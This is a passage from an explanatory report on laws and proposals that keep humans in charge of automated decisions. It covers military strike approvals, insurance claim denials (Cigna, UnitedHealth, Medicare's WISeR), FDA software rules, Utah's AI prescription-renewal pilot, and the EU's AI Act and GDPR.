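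Governments could also keep tamper-resistant records of each approval for inspectors to sample. Suppose an army carried out 1,000 strikes, 5% of them without human approval. Inspectors who checked 50 records at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. But they would need a complete list of strikes, and an army that wanted to cheat would leave the unapproved ones off. Inspectors could compare the list with satellite images, at least for strikes that caused enough damage to be visible from space. The army would also have to let foreigners see records of how it picks targets, which most armies would be very reluctant to do.

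Even an accurate record of a human approval shows only that someone pressed a button. The record could also include how long the approval took and what was on the screen. An approval after two seconds would suggest that the person hadn't considered the decision carefully, but taking ten minutes would be little proof that they had.

Inspectors can examine a weapon's fuel tank, ammunition and sensors to estimate how far it can go, how much it can destroy and whether it can recognise a person. This is a good reason to prefer the ICRC's limits to a general promise of human control. Inspectors would still have to worry about software updates, although an update can't increase the amount of fuel a drone carries.

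Promises about nuclear launches are even harder to check, since no country will let a rival inspect its command system. If China doubted that the United States was keeping people in charge, it might automate part of its own response, and American planners could reason the same way about China. Promises that can't be verified do little to calm that fear. They can still matter inside each country, because officers train according to them, engineers design systems around them, and an official told to break one can cite it when refusing.

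## Rules for automated decisions in medicine, insurance and public services

Rules that reserve decisions for humans should be easier to enforce in civilian life than in war, because a judge can make an insurance company hand over its records. Civilian lawmakers have also tried rules that let a machine decide if someone has approved it first or a person can overturn its decision.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who must decide | What the rule covers | Penalty |
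|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy | A licensed professional | Making therapeutic decisions or holding therapeutic conversations | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Required human decision-maker | California's SB 1120, on health insurance | A licensed clinician competent in the matter | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Administrative penalties, and a wilful violation can be a crime |
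| Required oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | The machine may decide if a person can override it | Any use on a list of high-risk systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Approval before sale | US law on medical devices | The regulator decides whether the product may be sold | Analysing medical images, or giving advice a clinician can't check | Seizure, injunction or prosecution |
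| Right to human review | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A person, with some exceptions | Decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

The Illinois and California laws require a person to make the decision, while the other three can allow a machine to make it. The laws also define "decision" differently, which matters most when software only gives advice.

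### Illinois's ban on AI therapists

Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through an AI system unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The professional can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and billing, and to draft treatment plans that she reviews and approves. AI can't make therapeutic decisions alone, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or try to detect their emotions.

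The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A general chatbot that makes no such claim may also fall outside the ban, even if a suicidal person confides in it as they would in a therapist. The ban's reach therefore depends partly on how a company describes its product.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy keeps a trained person in charge for people who already have a therapist, but it may leave someone who has waited six months for an appointment with nobody. An AI that is worse than a therapist could still be better than no help at all, or it could make a desperate person worse. Illinois has no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

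### Who may refuse care in California

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. If the insurer refuses, a hospital can still provide the treatment, but many patients can't afford it, so the refusal can determine whether they get it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. *California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024) reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health.

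The ban on software covers only decisions that go against the patient. Insurance staff without a medical licence may also approve requests. This asymmetry is sensible, since a wrong approval wastes money while a wrong refusal can kill. It also saves clinicians' time. If an insurer received 100,000 requests and could approve 85,000 without a clinician, its clinicians could spend ten minutes on each of the rest in 2,500 hours, compared with about 16,700 hours for all of them. (Another sentence in the law reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, so it is less clear that software may approve requests by itself.)

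California's regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, though the law sets no amount. A health care service plan, the most common kind of health insurer in the state, commits a crime if it wilfully violates the law (California Legislature, 2025).

SB 1120 changed less than its nickname, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, suggests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, earlier law already gave these decisions to licensed clinicians. The new law explicitly bars software from replacing them and adds duties for insurers that use it. For example, the software can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

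Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to use an algorithm as the sole basis for refusing care, which would still allow a doctor to sign off on the algorithm's refusal with little review. Texas bars automated systems from making such a refusal, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

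### Cigna's bulk reviews and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The insurer Cigna was sued over claim denials that its doctors had signed. Cigna's software, PxDx, compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's physicians used it to deny thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". Their original complaint, from July 2023, alleged that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take 100 hours to review, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

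Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. The judge later dismissed part of the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The need to show standing weakens any human-only rule in practice, because patients usually can't tell whether software produced a refusal.

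Two plaintiffs remain. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue from late October to March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the first complaint. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

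The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers manage benefits under Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the company used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

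The surviving claims rest on a promise in UnitedHealth's documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the judge refused. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the program's estimate, which would be much better evidence of how much authority the program had in practice than either side's description.

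In August 2026, the parties were still disputing a late defence about the premiums patients had paid, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). At that time, no court had ruled in either the Cigna or the UnitedHealth case on whether the insurer let software decide.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

While states were restricting AI in private insurance, the federal government introduced it into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. In a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS, the agency in charge, estimates that waste accounts for 25% of US healthcare spending. It plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

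CMS says that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request under WISeR, much as California requires. WISeR differs in that it pays the reviewers' employers a percentage of the savings from reduced spending (DLA Piper, 2026). CMS believes this won't encourage refusals, because it will monitor them and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot.

Whether that works depends on how many wrong refusals CMS finds. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earned $1,000 from each wrong refusal and CMS detected one in 20. The penalty would have to exceed $20,000 per detected case to make wrong refusals unprofitable. A company might also limit wrong refusals for other reasons, such as its reputation. But under this arrangement, the clinicians who review claims work for a company that gains when they refuse them.

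In Texas, about 62% of requests received initial approval, and physician review of the others raised this to 84%, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved later. The first reviews may often have been wrong, or doctors may have left out documents and then supplied them.

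By comparison, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. A CMS official said he expected some difference at the start. The rates were also unlikely to match because CMS chose services for WISeR that it suspected were wasteful.

Delay is a more direct concern. The office of Senator Cantwell, a critic of the pilot, reports that one hospital system, the University of Washington's, waited 15 to 20 days for answers that should take three days, or one day in urgent cases. It also reports that almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for spinal injections for pain. The digital rights group EFF, which also opposes the pilot, sued for WISeR's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. EFF says they show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm, though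 such reports don't establish that delay caused the harm.

Based on earlier claims for the selected services, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* suggests that the first-year effect will probably be modest. CMS planned to start exempting physicians with high approval rates in July, according to RISE's *New report*. That would free reviewers for harder cases. In a June letter, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's waiting times, refusals and appeals. Researchers would need the same data to judge the pilot.

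### When the FDA treats advice as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a person to make any particular medical decision. It regulates the product. Software for doctors escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
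- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood-test result.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The AI in the MASAI breast-screening trial would fail the first criterion because it analyzes mammograms, even though a radiologist also reads them. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion.

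The FDA interprets the fourth criterion in light of automation bias. It reasons that people rely more on a machine when they have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, however clear its explanations are. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking may be exempt from regulation, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The Swedish dispatch model would probably be a device in the United States because dispatch decisions are urgent.

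This is a better test than asking who has the final say, because it considers whether the clinician has the time and information to disagree. But it considers only the time and information the developer intends the clinician to have. A hospital can buy software designed for an unhurried consultation and give its doctors two minutes per patient.

The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a medical device. The FDA still interprets the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic. A doctor who sees one drug has less to compare than a doctor who sees three, and the software's own analysis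 partly determines whether only one option is appropriate.

Lawyers disagree about the size of the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA didn't seek public comment. Besides their commercial objection, critics of the earlier version made the legal argument that the FDA had imposed conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

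Regulators can allow a medical device to make decisions that a clinician would otherwise make. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The maker first had to show how accurate the system was. For a narrow task like this one, that requirement may protect patients better than having a doctor sign off on every result.

### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

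State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah has waived its requirements for a company called Doctronic as an experiment, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that other states, by contrast, have passed laws to reserve professional licences for humans.

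Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common drugs for up to 90 days. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

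The AI's authority is supposed to grow in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it takes effect. In the later phases, doctors check decisions only afterwards. For the second phase, Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, in which doctors could find far fewer errors.

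Fierce Healthcare also reports the results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. This table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
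| AI referred the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor considered the referral overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor supported matter most, because renewals like these would go straight to a pharmacy once doctors stopped approving them in advance. They aren't necessarily dangerous. The company analyzed the disagreements and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state reviewed those analyses and had received no reports of serious safety incidents by its update about three months into the pilot.

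However, the 97% agreement rate after a second review is biased upward. The second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the AI's recommendation before they judged a case, automation bias could also explain some of their agreement. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and an independent evaluation has begun.

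In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had heard about the programme only after launch. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answers the concern about phase one, but the board's objection will be stronger in phase two.

Refusing to delegate can also harm patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Pavelle has a financial interest in this argument, and quicker renewals would remove only some of that difficulty. Utah says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because the pilot will measure most of them in later phases.

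### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets machines take part in high-risk decisions but requires people to oversee them. Article 14 has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | How anyone measures "effectively" |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | How much risk may remain |
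| 3 | Safeguards must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The developer builds them in or specifies them for the user | What happens if the user's workplace makes them impractical |
| 4 | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system | How much time they get for each case |
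| 5 | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, two competent people must each confirm it | Police and border agencies can be exempt if the law considers this disproportionate |

Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles address several of the conditions a human check needs, but they don't explicitly require that overseers have independent information, or protect an overseer whose manager resents her for stopping the system. Overseers' awareness of automation bias may not help much, since no known remedy reliably removes the bias.

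The duties apply to two groups of systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. The second is AI for listed uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Essential services include public benefits, health insurance pricing, emergency dispatch and the triage of emergency patients. The list clearly covers the Swedish dispatch model, although the model only gives advice.

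Under the Act, a listed system is exempt if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The exemption therefore depends on something close to effective authority. But the developer makes the initial assessment, and has a reason to describe its product as preparatory. Systems that profile people aren't exempt, so a program that predicts individual patients' health probably doesn't qualify.

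None of this has been tested in practice. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies more time to prepare and postpones whatever protection Article 14 provides for patients.

### The SCHUFA judgment

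Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives Europeans the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. People generally keep some safeguards even in these cases. For example, when the exception is based on a contract or consent, they can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

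The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each result. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave borrowers unprotected, since the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't be responsible for the decision.

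The judgment makes effective authority a legal test, though a vague one. Decisions that match the score don't prove that a banker relied on it, because a careful banker might refuse the same people after reading about their unpaid debts. A better test would be whether the banker's decision changes when the score does, as with the mark on the Swedish dispatcher's screen.

Human review after the fact works much better for loans than for emergencies. A rejected borrower can apply again next month, but if a system sends an ambulance elsewhere, the patient who needed it may die before anyone reviews the decision.

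### Whether the rules change outcomes

There is very little evidence that any of these rules has saved lives or reduced wrongful refusals. Researchers could test SB 1120 by comparing refusals in California before and after 2025 with those in states that passed no similar law. They would also need independent doctors to judge a random sample of the refusals, because a drop could mean only that insurers had become less strict. Even a good study might find little effect, since California already required clinicians to make these decisions.

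The evidence of the problem these rules address is somewhat better. A US Senate committee found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals to cover care after hospital stays, according to NFP's *Court allows lawsuit over AI use in benefit denials to proceed*.

Older laws can stop a harmful system too. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set how many hours of home help disabled people received. Some people lost a large part of their care. In 2018, a state judge barred the system because Arkansas had adopted it without adequate public notice, a requirement that would also have applied to a change made without software.

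The main objection to requiring a human decision-maker is that a person can meet the requirement by signing off on decisions without reviewing them. Ben Green warns that human oversight can give false reassurance, and his warning applies to insurers as much as to governments. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and still complied, at least on paper, with a rule that a physician must decide.

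Lawmakers have tried to make it harder to defend approving a decision without reviewing it. California specifies what the clinician must consider, and requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for a refusal. Knowing that the doctor may call gives the reviewer a reason to read the file. Arizona requires independent judgment, which a court can enforce, though it is difficult to prove what a doctor was thinking. In *SCHUFA*, the court considered how much the score influenced the outcome, not just whether a person had signed off on it.

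These texts still regulate the process of human decisions more than their quality. None of them sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could require insurers to test their doctors by planting errors in cases and to report the share caught. Doctors who signed everything would catch none of them, even if the insurer's paperwork was in order.
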